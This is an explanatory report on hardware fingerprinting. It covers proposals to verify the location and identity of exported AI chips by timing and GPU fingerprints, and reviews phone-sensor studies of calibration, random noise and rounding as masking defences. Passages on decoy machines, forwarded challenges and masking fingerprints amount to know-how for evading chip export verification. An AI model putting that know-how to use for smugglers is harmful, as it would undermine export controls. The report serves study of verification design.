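# Calibration and noise as defences against hardware fingerprints, and what they imply for tracking AI chips

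## What a hardware fingerprint is and how it could track AI chips

A hardware fingerprint is a set of measurements that identifies one physical device through small differences from its manufacture. For example, the sensors in two phones of the same model behave slightly differently, and a program that measures them closely enough can tell the phones apart. *Exploring Ways To Mitigate Sensor-Based Smartphone Fingerprinting* (Das, Borisov and Caesar, 2015) traces the idea to 1960, when the US government tracked mobile radio transmitters by the peculiarities of their signals. Researchers later recognised network cards and computer clocks in similar ways, and Das and colleagues showed that a web page could recognise a phone from less than a minute of motion-sensor readings.

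In 2026 researchers proposed the same technique for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. They wanted to check where exported chips end up. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips since 2022 to limit China's supply, but smugglers get around the rules. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million. In this report, the operator holds and runs the chips and controls their surroundings, while the verifier wants to know which chip is responding and where it is.

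### Why two devices of one model differ

A phone's accelerometer contains a tiny movable mass between fixed electrodes. Acceleration shifts the mass towards one electrode, which changes the capacitance on the two sides, and a circuit converts the difference into a voltage. According to Das and colleagues, the gaps between the electrodes vary slightly from one sensor to the next, as does the flexibility of the mass. Either variation changes the voltage that a given acceleration produces. A gyroscope contains a vibrating mass that is pushed sideways when the phone turns, and small imperfections in its structure also distort its readings.

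In a processor, the variation is in the transistors. *Arbiter PUF* (2025) explains that their length, width, oxide thickness and doping (the impurities that set how silicon conducts) differ from chip to chip even when the factory uses the same mask and process. According to *ClusterBench* (2026), such differences change the maximum clock frequency of each die, the piece of silicon carrying the circuit, and the current that leaks through it.

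The effect is large enough to matter to people who only want their programs to run fast. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) measured more than 90% of the GPUs in five large computing clusters and collected over 18,800 hours of data. Performance varied by 8% on average, and by 22% for the most affected workload, although every GPU within a cluster was the same model. On Longhorn, a Texas cluster of 416 GPUs, all the chips had a maximum clock speed setting of 1,530 MHz but ran at roughly 1,300 to 1,440 MHz. The pattern held across days of the week and times of day.

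A difference in speed isn't enough to identify a chip, because speed also depends on operating conditions. Part of the variation that Sinha and colleagues measured came from power management and cooling, and temperatures on Longhorn spread over more than 30 °C. The same chip may run faster in a colder room. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) describes this as the central tension in designing physically unclonable functions, which are circuits that turn manufacturing variation into a device-specific output. The variation must be strong enough to distinguish devices, yet insensitive enough to the surroundings that each device can reproduce its own output. Fingerprinting programs for GPUs therefore measure finer traits than overall speed, such as the order in which parts of the chip finish work they started together.

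### From a measurement to an identity

The first step is enrolment, in which someone measures the device while its identity is certain and stores the result. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose enrolling a chip before it goes on sale by running a fingerprinting program on it and recording the output. Later, the verifier asks for another run and compares the new output with the record.

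Because of measurement noise, two runs on the same chip differ a little, so the verifier needs a rule for how close is close enough. Tee and Happel treat each fingerprint as a list of numbers and define the distance between fingerprints $F$ and $G$ as

$$d(F,G)=\sum_i |F_i-G_i|,$$

the sum of the absolute differences. A new fingerprint then belongs to whichever enrolled GPU has the closest record.

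That rule always returns some GPU, even for a chip that nobody enrolled. Radio transmitters present the same problem, which *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) calls unacceptable because a rogue device is identified as the legitimate device it most resembles. The remedy is for the verifier to reject any measurement whose distance from the match exceeds a threshold. *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope* (2026) computes a separate threshold for each transmitter, using a chosen percentile of the distances between that transmitter's enrolled measurements and their centre. At the 95th percentile, one in twenty of the device's own enrolled measurements would fail. A false alarm occurs when a genuine, unaltered device fails to match its own record, and tightening the threshold to keep out unenrolled devices causes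 more false alarms.

Specialists in biometrics use the term identification for working out which of $N$ devices this is by searching for the closest record. Verification checks whether a device is the one it claims to be, which requires comparing it with only one record. IEEE's *Biometric identification* explains that the search gets harder as the list grows because every additional record adds another chance of a coincidental match. If one comparison gives a false match with probability $p$, and the comparisons are independent, a search through $N$ records gives at least one false match with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at one in a million and 100,000 enrolled chips, that probability is about 9.5%, compared with one in a million for verification.

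A location test on an AI chip is verification, because the chip claims an identity that the verifier already has on record. Tee and Happel nevertheless report an identification score, as the phone studies do. Their re-identification accuracy, the share of new fingerprints matched to the right enrolled device, reached 100% in small-scale tests. This score does not measure how often the method would reject a chip from outside the enrolled set.

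What an evader has to achieve also depends on this distinction. Masking is any deliberate change that makes a device's fingerprint harder to recognise. Calibration does this by measuring and correcting a device's systematic errors, which makes devices more alike. Obfuscation adds random changes to the output, and quantisation rounds the output so coarsely that small differences disappear. Impersonation is harder, because a device's output must closely match the record of another particular device. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) draw a similar distinction for face recognition in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, where they tested 82 algorithms for detecting such tricks. They separate the person who wants to get into someone else's bank account from the person who wants to enter a casino unrecognised.

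Masking a phone's fingerprint prevents a website from recognising the phone as a past visitor's, because the website's search returns the wrong phone or none. In a verification test, masking a chip's fingerprint makes the chip fail to match its own record. The operator wants to avoid that failure, unless honest chips fail so often that the verifier overlooks it.

### Timing an answer to bound a distance

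*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), advises against relying on satellite positioning to locate chips, because false GPS signals are cheap to produce and real ones often do not reach chips inside a data centre. The report favours delay-based location verification, which uses a chip's response time to set an upper limit on its distance from a trusted server.

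The server stands at a known position, and engineers call it a landmark. It sends the chip a challenge, an unpredictable input. The chip computes an answer that depends on the challenge and sends it back. The server checks the answer and notes the round-trip time $t$ between sending and receiving. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light $c$, or 200,000 km per second, so the chip must lie within a circle around the server of radius

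$$r=\tfrac{1}{2}\,t\times\tfrac{2}{3}\,c.$$

The factor of one half is there because the message covers the distance twice. Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the radius.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) located a rented Nvidia B200, a recent AI chip, by timing its replies to 169 measuring stations on the public RIPE Atlas network. The nearest station received its reply in 0.79 milliseconds. Halving that for the one-way trip gives 0.395 milliseconds, so at 200 km per millisecond the chip was at most 79 km away. They discarded one station that reported a physically impossible time. The other 168 together placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre that the provider had named, and ruled out all eleven decoy locations. The method is far less precise without a measuring point nearby. In another of their measurements,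 the tightest limit on a machine in Sofia was a distance of 3,168 km from a measuring point, and the timing test accepted both Sofia and Reykjavik as possible locations.

A quick reply is strong evidence that the responding device is near the landmark, because an operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A slow reply is hardly any evidence of location, since it could come from almost anywhere. The 79 km limit assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, but radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. Using the vacuum speed would give a limit that nobody can beat, but would raise it to about 118 km. IAPS tried this with real response times and judged that chips close to a landmark would then often fail to prove that they were close, perhaps in more than half of cases.

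The technique is close to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary prototype has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, and estimates that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is building its own version. According to TechInformed, citing Reuters, it is software that customers install themselves, and it will come first to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

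### Knowing which chip answered

A timing test locates whatever device sent the reply. An operator could declare that a chip is in one country, move it to another, and leave a different machine in the declared data centre to answer the challenges. The replies would arrive quickly and the distance calculation would be correct, but for the wrong chip. Tee and Happel call the machine left behind a decoy. Alpay and Alpay raise a related possibility, in which the operator forwards the challenge to a compliant machine elsewhere and returns its timely reply. In both cases the test is useless unless the verifier can tell which chip produced the answer.

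Current proposals rely on an attestation key, a secret stored in the chip and different for every chip, which signs the chip's messages and so proves which chip sent them. This works only if the key stays secret. IAPS listed that as an assumption of the whole scheme and left the cryptography largely to later research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats extraction of the key as the main security issue, since other chips could then impersonate the tracked one, and says it is unclear how well the H100's key is secured. James Petrie, a compute-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the die, where it is very small and difficult to remove. The article adds that a motivated actor might still try.

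Tee and Happel propose replacing the chip's stored key with a fingerprint, so that proof of identity comes from how the silicon behaves. Their concern is that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing system, which supplies the keys, to resist advanced attackers with physical access to the chip, and an operator has that access. Each challenge carries a random number, or seed, that changes the expected fingerprint. Without the seed, an operator could save one answer and send it again after moving the chip. In the same year, Alpay and Alpay described a similar combination of fingerprint and timing to help customers who rent GPUs they cannot inspect and that may not offer them an attestation key. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a rival way of locating chips, describes Tee and Happel's method as a complement because it identifies a chip without establishing its location.

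Replacing the key with a fingerprint makes the distance estimate less precise. One run of Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds, and the verifier must subtract that time before converting the rest of the delay into a distance. At 100 km per millisecond, a 1% uncertainty in the running time makes the distance uncertain by 2,900 km. Tee and Happel require a consistent running time, but they publish no measurement of how much their program's running time varies. They also require that nobody can produce the right fingerprint in time without live access to the chip, and they call this condition difficult.

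That last requirement concerns impersonation. Their paper does not discuss masking, and the experiments that measured it mostly used phones. Das and colleagues tested calibration and obfuscation as ways to protect a phone's owner from websites that track visitors, and *Smartphone Fingerprinting Via Motion Sensors* (2016) also examined whether the protection impaired ordinary use of the sensors. In those studies, the owner gained privacy whenever recognition failed. The operator of an AI chip has far more control over the machine, but must also answer the verifier's challenge and match a record made before the sale. What can a verifier who faces such an operator learn from the phone results?

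## Laboratory tests of calibration and noise on phone sensors

The phone experiments measured how much of a fingerprint a simple defence removes and which parts remain. In *Tracking Mobile Web Users Through Motion Sensors*, a 2016 paper that expands their 2015 study, Das, Borisov and Caesar first tested how well a website recognises a phone. They then calibrated the sensors or added noise to the readings, and ran the recognition program again.

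### How the website recognised a phone

The researchers started with 30 laboratory phones of five models, including 14 Samsung Nexus S phones. Each phone opened a web page whose script read the accelerometer and gyroscope about 100 times a second, without needing the owner's permission. They took ten samples per phone in each setting, each lasting five to eight seconds. The phone lay on a desk or rested in the hand of a seated person, while its speaker was silent, played an inaudible 20 kHz tone, or played a popular song. They tested with sound because gyroscopes respond to it, each slightly differently.

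Volunteers recruited by email and social media then visited the same page with their own phones, which they placed on a desk. Of the 76 phones that sent data, 63 sent enough to use. Adding the laboratory phones made a set of 93.

The program turned each sample into four streams of numbers: the overall strength of the acceleration, and the rate of rotation around each of three axes. It computed 25 features from each stream. Ten were temporal, such as the mean and the maximum, and fifteen were spectral, describing how the signal's strength is spread over different frequencies. Das and colleagues kept the 70 most useful of the 100 features. Of these, 49 came from the gyroscope and 44 were spectral, which helps to explain what happened when they tried to hide the phones' identities.

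Das and colleagues then used classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to match samples to phones. They trained each classifier on half of each phone's samples and tested it on the other half, repeating this over ten random splits. They tried six kinds of classifier and reported the best score, which usually came from a method that combines many decision trees.

The score is the F-score. For a given phone, precision $P$ is the share of samples attributed to it that really came from it, and recall $R$ is the share of its own samples that the classifier attributed to it. The F-score is their harmonic mean,

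$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which stays low if either is low. Precision of 90% and recall of 50% give an F-score of 64%, against an ordinary average of 70%. Das and colleagues averaged precision and recall over all the phones before combining them. Random guessing among 30 phones would score about 3%.

Without masking, the classifier scored 99% for the laboratory phones on a desk in silence and 93% for phones held in the hand. It scored 95% for the volunteers' phones and 96% for all 93 phones. The score fell by only about four points when the number of phones rose from 10 to 93, and two training samples per phone were enough for 98% in the laboratory.

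### Correcting offset and gain

The error model behind both kinds of masking is a straight line. If $a$ is the true acceleration along one axis and $m$ is the sensor's reading, then

$$m=O+S\,a,$$

where $O$ is the offset, a constant error, and $S$ is the gain, a scaling error. A perfect sensor has $O=0$ and $S=1$. The mean of each stream was its most distinctive feature, and an offset shifts the mean directly, so Das and colleagues expected that removing the offset would make phones harder to tell apart.

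Gravity makes the accelerometer easy to calibrate because it provides a known input. When a phone is at rest with one axis pointing up, the true value on that axis is $+g$, or 9.81 m/s². Turned over, it is $-g$. The two readings are $m_+=O+Sg$ and $m_-=O-Sg$. Adding them cancels the gain term and subtracting them cancels the offset:

$$O=\frac{m_++m_-}{2},\qquad S=\frac{m_+-m_-}{2g}.$$

If an axis reads 10.11 m/s² facing up and −9.71 m/s² facing down, its offset is (10.11 − 9.71)/2 = 0.20 m/s², and its gain is (10.11 + 9.71)/(2 × 9.81) = 1.0102. Subtracting the offset and dividing by the gain corrects any later reading. A reading of 5.25 m/s², for example, becomes (5.25 − 0.20)/1.0102, or 5.00 m/s². Das and colleagues took ten measurements in each of six positions, two for each axis, and averaged the results.

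The gyroscope has no equivalent of gravity, so they had to supply the rotation themselves. They turned each phone by hand through 180° around each axis, ten times in each direction, and compared the angle that the gyroscope measured with the true one. An offset in the rate of rotation accumulates for as long as the turn lasts, so the durations $t_1$ and $t_2$ of two opposite turns enter the formulas. With measured angles $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ in radians,

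$$O=\frac{\theta_++\theta_-}{t_1+t_2},\qquad S=\frac{\theta_+-\theta_--O(t_1-t_2)}{2\pi}.$$

This was much less precise, because nobody can turn a phone by hand at a steady speed and adding up separate readings only approximates the angle. They also found that a gyroscope's offset changed with the phone's orientation, so a single constant could not fully describe it. Calibrating both sensors took about 12 minutes per phone. They thought that was too much to ask of volunteers, so they calibrated only the 30 laboratory phones.

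### Why one corrected sensor did not hide the phone

When the phones lay on a desk in silence, calibration cut the accelerometer's F-score from 96% to 71%. The gyroscope's F-score rose from 95% to 97%, which the paper does not explain. With both sensors combined, the score fell from 99% to 97% on the desk and from 93% to 91% in the hand.

A website receives the accelerometer and gyroscope streams together, and its classifier uses whatever differences remain between the phones. The gyroscope alone identified phones at 97%, so a website could still have identified them that well even if the accelerometer data had revealed nothing about the phone.

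The accelerometer wasn't anonymous either. A score of 71% among 30 phones is far above chance, and far above the roughly 17% a classifier would get by identifying which of the five models a phone was and then guessing. Calibration removes a constant offset and a constant gain from each axis but leaves any other irregularity in the readings.

Das and colleagues attributed the gyroscope result to their manual procedure and called calibration promising if manufacturers could measure the errors more precisely. They may be right, but they had no precise rotating equipment to test this. The accelerometer result is some evidence against expecting too much from better calibration, since they calibrated that sensor comparatively well and its readings still identified the phone most of the time.

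### Adding noise the size of the natural errors

In the slides for their talk on the paper, Das and colleagues described the two defences as opposite extremes. Calibration maps every phone to the same point, while obfuscation scatters one phone over many points. To do the scattering, they picked a random offset $O_r$ and gain $S_r$ for each browsing session and replaced every reading $m$ by

$$\frac{m-O_r}{S_r}.$$

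The ranges came from the errors measured in the 30 phones: ±0.5 m/s² for the accelerometer's offset, ±0.1 radians per second for the gyroscope's, and 0.95 to 1.05 for the gain. Suppose the uncorrected axis from the example above reads 10.11. With an offset of 0.3 and a gain of 0.98, the website receives 10.01. On a later visit, with an offset of −0.4 and a gain of 1.03, it receives 10.20. For the owner, the change is roughly like switching to another phone of ordinary quality.

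This worked much better than calibration, as the F-scores for the 30 laboratory phones show (in percent, without sound):

| Setting and sensor | Unmasked | Calibrated | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk, accelerometer | 96 | 71 | 43 |
| Desk, gyroscope | 95 | 97 | 73 |
| Desk, both | 99 | 97 | 75 |
| Hand, accelerometer | 88 | 69 | 46 |
| Hand, gyroscope | 83 | 85 | 46 |
| Hand, both | 93 | 91 | 51 |

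An advantage of obfuscation is that it doesn't require knowing a particular phone's errors. The random offset masks the gyroscope's true offset even if that offset is hard to measure well. For all 93 phones, the score with both sensors fell from 96% to 55%. Das and colleagues attributed the larger drop partly to the larger set of phones, and expected noise to work even better with more phones.

Even so, 55% is a long way from anonymity. Random guessing among 93 phones would score about 1%.

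### What louder noise left behind

Das and colleagues then increased the noise by widening all the ranges together, and tested the 93 phones again. At ten times the natural range, the F-score fell from 55% to about 40%. Increasing the range to fifty times the natural one lowered the score by at most another ten points.

The returns diminish because this kind of noise hardly touches the spectral features. Within one session, every reading on an axis undergoes the same subtraction and the same division. Subtracting a constant changes only the zero-frequency part of a signal. Dividing by a constant scales all the frequencies equally, so the shape of the spectrum stays the same however large the constant is. One of the features, the spectral centroid, shows this directly. Das and colleagues define it in the appendix to their 2015 study as the average frequency, weighted by strength:

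$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,m_i}{\sum_i m_i},$$

where $m_i$ is here the strength of the signal at frequency $f_i$. Dividing every $m_i$ by the same gain changes the top and the bottom of the fraction equally, and $\mu$ does not move. The random offset and gain hide how far a sensor's readings are shifted and stretched. They don't hide how the readings fluctuate from moment to moment, and 44 of the 70 features describe those fluctuations.

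Das and colleagues had to change the timing of the readings to disturb their spectrum. They inserted extra readings at random moments between the real ones and gave each a random offset and gain. A browser delivers readings at slightly irregular intervals, so the fingerprinting program draws a smooth curve through them and samples it evenly, and the extra readings bent that curve. With offset and gain ranges ten times the natural size and a 20% to 40% chance of an insertion at each reading, the F-score for the 93 phones fell to between 15% and 20%. The set contained about 20 models, so a classifier that recognised only the model would do about as well, being right roughly a fifth of the time.

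### How sound restored the fingerprint

Playing sound through the phone's speaker made almost no difference to phones without obfuscation, which the classifier already recognised nearly perfectly. With obfuscation, a song raised the score for the 30 laboratory phones from 75% to 93% on a desk and from 51% to 72% in the hand. The inaudible tone added only one percentage point for the laboratory phones on a desk, but it raised the score for the full set of 93 phones from 55% to 75%.

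Das and colleagues think that sound brings out secondary features, which the classifier hardly needs until a mask hides the main ones. The result suggests that a fingerprint's strength depends on what the device is doing during the measurement, so a party that can choose that activity may learn more than one that only observes. A verifier that sends a challenge to an AI chip also chooses the chip's activity, but the phone data do not show that AI chips would respond in the same way.

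The claim that a mask "reduces identification to 55%" applies to one website's method, with no sound playing. The phone's owner cannot know in advance which stimulus the website will use.

### Noise with a mathematical guarantee

Das and colleagues also tried a method inspired by differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what an output reveals about the data behind it. A random procedure $K$ meets the standard with privacy budget $\varepsilon$ if, for any two sufficiently similar datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ and any set of outcomes $T$,

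$$\Pr[K(D_1)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D_2)\in T].$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the two datasets produce nearly the same outputs. Their adaptation treats each phone as a dataset, and the procedure picks the phone's random offset and gain from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle but no upper limit. They had twelve quantities to hide, an offset and a gain for each of the three axes on two sensors, so they gave each quantity a twelfth of the privacy budget $\varepsilon$. The noise for each quantity was therefore $12/\varepsilon$ times as wide as that quantity's natural spread across the phones. At $\varepsilon=6$ the noise is twice as wide as the natural spread, and at $\varepsilon=1$ twelve times as wide.

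Das (2016), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Privacy Risks of Smartphone Sensor Fingerprinting*, his doctoral dissertation, worked out what this should guarantee. Let $p$ be the probability that a masked sample points to the right phone, and $p'$ the probability that it points to any particular one of the others. With $N$ phones, $p+(N-1)p'=1$. The privacy standard requires $p'$ to be at least $p/e^{\varepsilon}$. Putting these together gives

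$$p\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{N-1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

For 93 phones, the limit is about 81% at $\varepsilon=6$ and about 3% at $\varepsilon=1$.

At $\varepsilon=1$ the classifier still scored 26% in silence and 41% with the tone, around ten times the formula's limit. Das found that the limit held only from $\varepsilon=4$ upwards. His explanation is that the derivation treats the fingerprint as consisting entirely of twelve offsets and gains, but some of the classifier's features do not depend on either. The most informative features left under this noise were again spectral ones.

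White noise, which has equal strength at every frequency, does affect the spectral features. Das and colleagues added it to the Laplace noise at $\varepsilon=6$. When the signal was ten times as powerful as the white noise, the F-score dropped from 40–55% to 20–30%, depending on whether the tone was playing.

### What the masks cost the owner

A phone could prevent sensor fingerprinting by reporting no readings, so each score has to be weighed against how useful the masked readings still are. Das and colleagues built a simple step counter, had a participant walk 20 steps ten times with the phone in hand, and counted the steps again from the masked readings. For his dissertation, Das replayed the walking data 100 times under each mask, including the Laplace and white noise. The table gives average step counts, with standard deviations in brackets, and F-scores in silence. The F-scores are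 for the 93 phones, except the calibration score, which is for the 30 laboratory phones.

| Mask | F-score (%) | Steps, ten walks | Steps, 100 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 20 (0) | 20 (0) |
| Calibration | 97 | 20.1 (0.3) | 20.1 (0.3) |
| Noise in the natural range | 55 | 20.1 (0.3) | 20.1 (0.6) |
| Noise at ten times the range | 40 | 19.9 (1.7) | 20.6 (1.4) |
| Ten times the range, with inserted readings | 15 | 25.1 (4.6) | 42.9 (15.1) |
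| Laplace noise, $\varepsilon=6$ | 40 | not reported | 20.5 (1.1) |
| Laplace and white noise | 20 | not reported | 73.9 (9.1) |

Masking had very little effect on the step counter until the F-score fell to about 40%, below which the counter became useless. Inserted readings produced five extra steps on average in the original test and more than twenty in the replays, and white noise produced more than fifty.

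The step counter began to miscount when the masks changed how the signal fluctuates. It can handle readings that are all shifted by the same amount, because a stride still shows up as a rise and a fall, but false rises and falls cause errors. The features that survived the mild masks are properties of those same fluctuations, so removing them also made the count less accurate.

It is less clear how far this trade-off extends beyond step counting. Das and colleagues expected that a 3-D game might need the unaltered readings, and proposed that the phone's operating system add noise unless the owner allowed an application to see the originals. In a later study, hundreds of people played a tilt-controlled game with masked sensors, a more demanding test than counting steps.

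### How far a fingerprint moves by itself

A fingerprint also changes when nobody is trying to hide it. Das and colleagues took readings from 17 of the laboratory phones on 3 September 2015, outdoors at about 33 °C and in an office at 23 °C. They repeated this on 9 October, when it was about 17 °C outdoors and the office was set to the same temperature as before. They then trained the classifier on one set of conditions and tested it on another. These are the F-scores in percent, without sound:

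| Trained on | September, indoors | September, outdoors | October, indoors | October, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, indoors (23 °C) | 100 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| September, outdoors (33 °C) | 90 | 100 | 81 | 75 |
| October, indoors (23 °C) | 89 | 77 | 100 | 97 |
| October, outdoors (17 °C) | 86 | 82 | 99 | 100 |

The classifier scored 75% when trained on the hot day and tested on the cold one. This matched its score with obfuscation on a desk, though that test used 30 phones and this one used 17. With the tone playing, the lowest score was 69%. The two sets of office readings, taken five weeks apart at the same temperature, gave 89% and 90%. With only 17 phones, a ten-point drop means the classifier fails on about two of them.

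Moving the phones might account for part of these losses. In *Every Move You Make*, Das, Borisov and Chou (2018) concluded that the 2016 work had significantly overestimated its accuracy, because it took training and test samples from a single session in which the phone stayed in one place. A classifier can then learn how the phone is lying on the desk as well as what its sensors are like. In the temperature test, the phones did move between sessions, but in October, carrying them from the office into the cooler air outside caused a loss of only one to three points in silence. Heat is therefore a more likely cause of the largest drops than movement alone. The five-week loss is harder to interpret, because two dates are too few to separate ageing from other differences between the sessions.

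Researchers have since found that temperature affects the fingerprints of other hardware. *From Hardware Fingerprint to Access Token* (2024) reports a significant effect on small connected devices at −23 °C and 52 °C, temperatures that are rare in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) improved recognition of Bluetooth devices by giving the classifier each device's temperature as well as its radio signal.

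Natural drift limits how strict a verifier's test can be. If an honest device's fingerprint changes this much between a hot day and a cold one, the verifier has to accept a wider range of measurements, record the device under several conditions, or correct for temperature. Accepting a wider range also makes a mild mask harder to detect.

### Which results carry over

The experiment was small, with at most 93 phones, only 30 for calibration and 17 for temperature, and the gyroscope calibration was crude. Using a single session affects both the masked and unmasked scores, so a website trying to recognise the same phones on different days would probably have scored lower than 75% or 55%.

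Retraining matters more for chip tracking. After calibrating the phones, Das and colleagues made new fingerprints from the corrected readings and retrained the classifiers on them, so the classifiers never had to match a calibrated phone to a record made before calibration. For obfuscation, they altered all the sensor data before computing any features, which implies that they trained the classifiers on noisy samples. The random noise must have differed between training and test samples, since a constant change would have been as easy to learn as the phone's original error.

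Retraining on noisy samples is realistic for a website, because it only ever receives noisy readings from a phone that always adds noise. Retraining also helps the website, since the classifier learns to ignore the features that the noise has spoiled. The verifier in Tee and Happel's proposal would instead hold a record made before the chip was sold and before anyone had masked it. Matching a masked chip to that record is probably harder than anything the classifiers did in these tests, so masking might cause more failed matches than the phone scores suggest.

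The classifier always had to choose one of the enrolled phones, so its F-scores don't measure how often an honest or a masked device would fail to match its own old record.

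## Masking tests with hundreds of phones and with radio transmitters

Sensor fingerprints identify phones much less reliably when strangers measure their own phones. Bojinov, Boneh and colleagues (2014), in *Mobile Device Identification via Sensor Fingerprinting*, tried the same method in a laboratory and on a public website. Their fingerprint was two numbers, the accelerometer's offset and gain along the axis perpendicular to the screen. A web page calculated them after the owner laid the phone face up and then face down.

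The laboratory set had 33 devices: 17 iPhones and iPod Touches, and 16 Motorola Droids. The researchers matched each device's second measurement to the closest first measurement, using the distance

$$d=(O_2-O_1)^2+M\,(S_2-S_1)^2,$$

where $M$ is a weight that compensates for gains varying much less than offsets. They matched all 33 devices correctly when $M$ was between about 200 and 1,000. They found that range on the same 33 devices, so the perfect score is somewhat flattering.

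The public website collected over 16,000 submissions in two weeks, and 3,583 devices submitted exactly twice. The method matched 298 of these, or 8.3%. Removing the devices that had submitted only once, and those whose two measurements differed most, raised the number to 543, or 15.1%. That is far better than guessing among thousands of devices, but the method still failed to match most of them.

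One reason is that two numbers don't carry much information. Bojinov and colleagues estimated that they carry 7.5 bits, equivalent to about 180 equally common fingerprints. Among 10,000 devices, more than 50 would share each fingerprint. The fingerprint was more useful when combined with the User-Agent string, a line of text in which the browser reports the phone's type and software. The string alone identified 544 devices, and the two together identified 1,900, or 53%.

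### Putting the phone down and picking it up again

The laboratory tests had the flaw of measuring each phone in a single session. To avoid this, Das and colleagues recruited 300 people online for *Every Move You Make* and had them measure their own phones in four sessions, alternating between resting the phone on a desk and holding it. They obtained usable data from 294 phones on desks and 256 in hands. The whole procedure took about two minutes, but everyone had to move the phone between the two desk sessions.

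The researchers first used the four data streams from the laboratory study, then increased the number to sixteen, adding separate accelerometer axes and the angles at which the phone was tilted. These are the accuracies in percent for extra trees, a classifier that combines many decision trees and did best in most of these tests:

| Setting and data | Tested on the same session | Tested on the other session |
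|---|---|---|
| Desk, 4 streams | 86 | 56 |
| Desk, 16 streams | 98 | 69 |
| Hand, 4 streams | 68 | 45 |
| Hand, 16 streams | 93 | 52 |

Combining several classifiers by a weighted vote raised the accuracy across sessions to 73% on a desk and 60% in the hand.

Even these scores may overstate how much the sensors reveal. When the phones lay on a desk, the most informative features came from the tilt angles. Das and colleagues attributed this to people placing their phones at different orientations, perhaps because of different covers. Someone who picks up a phone and puts it back on the same sloping desk a minute later will reproduce much of that angle. The classifier did about as well on 99 phones of one model, the iPhone 6, as on the mixed set. Das and colleagues took this as evidence that it relied on manufacturing differences within a model, but different desks or covers would also distinguish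 two iPhones.

### Phones that the classifier had never seen

A website also has to recognise when a visitor is new. Das and colleagues tested this by training their classifier on a random half of the phones and then running it on samples from all of them. If the classifier's confidence in its best match fell below a threshold, they counted the phone as unknown.

They measured the result by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random sample from a known phone gets a higher confidence than one from an unknown phone. It was 0.97 for phones on a desk and 0.94 for phones held in the hand. With a well-chosen confidence threshold, the combined score for recognising a phone as known and then naming it correctly was close to the accuracy without any unknown phones.

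The share of visits that come from unknown phones still matters a great deal. If 1,000 out of a million visits come from known phones and the test wrongly accepts 1% of unknown ones, it will produce about 10,000 false recognitions and at most 1,000 correct ones. Das and colleagues reported open-world results only for unmasked phones, so their results don't show how masking would affect the rejection of unknown phones.

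### Extrapolating to 100,000 phones

An earlier version of the study, *Smartphone Fingerprinting Via Motion Sensors*, used a different set of 610 phones and tried to predict accuracy for a much larger group of phones. The best classifier reached an F-score of 90% on the 400 phones with nine training samples each, but the researchers could not easily model its behaviour, so they based the prediction on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a sample to the phone with the closest training sample.

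They fitted one probability distribution to the distances between samples from the same phone, and another to the distances between samples from different phones. For each simulated test, they drew $N$ distances from the first distribution, one for each training sample of the right phone, and $N(D-1)$ from the second to represent the other $D-1$ phones. The classifier succeeded if the smallest distance came from the right phone. If $X$ is the smallest of the $N$ same-phone distances and $G(X)$ is the probability that a different-phone distance is smaller than $X$, the expected accuracy is

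$$A=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-G(X))^{N(D-1)}\right].$$

If each phone has one training sample and $G(X)$ is one in 100,000, the right phone is identified 99% of the time among 1,000 phones but only 37% of the time among 100,000. In the researchers' simulation, accuracy at 100,000 phones was 12% to 16%, depending on the number of training samples.

They called this projection conservative because their best classifier did much better than nearest neighbour on the real phones, with an F-score of 78%, against 54%, when each phone had three training samples. However, the data came from a single sitting of about a minute per phone. They later found a sharp drop when people moved their phones, which makes 12% doubtful as a lower limit. The 2018 version leaves the projection out.

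### Rounding compared with random noise

The same researchers developed quantisation as an alternative to obfuscation. They converted each accelerometer reading into a magnitude and two angles, then rounded the magnitude to the nearest 1 m/s² and the angles to the nearest 6°. They rounded the gyroscope's rate of rotation in equivalent steps. Two phones at rest that measure gravity as 9.75 and 9.92 m/s² would both report 10. Rounding can also exaggerate a small difference, since 9.49 becomes 9 and 9.51 becomes 10.

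For comparison, they applied random offsets of up to 1.5 m/s² to the accelerometer and random gains between 0.75 and 1.25. The offset range is three times as wide as the natural range from the laboratory study, and the gain range is five times as wide. On 545 phones, obfuscation cut the best classifier's F-score from 78% to 26%, and quantisation cut it to 32%. The nearest-neighbour classifier's score fell from 54% to 6% with obfuscation and to 18% with quantisation. The 2018 study also found obfuscation more effective than quantisation, especially against the classifier that used all sixteen streams.

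Making the angular steps coarser than 6° brought little further benefit. Das and colleagues said some accuracy remained because quantisation disturbs features such as the mean but not the spectral ones. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because rounding also flattens any fluctuation that stays within one step.

Quantisation is more practical than obfuscation because the phone can apply the same rule all the time. Obfuscation needs a new random offset and gain whenever the owner wants to appear as a new visitor, and the phone can only estimate when that is. If two websites receive readings altered by the same random values, they can link the visits.

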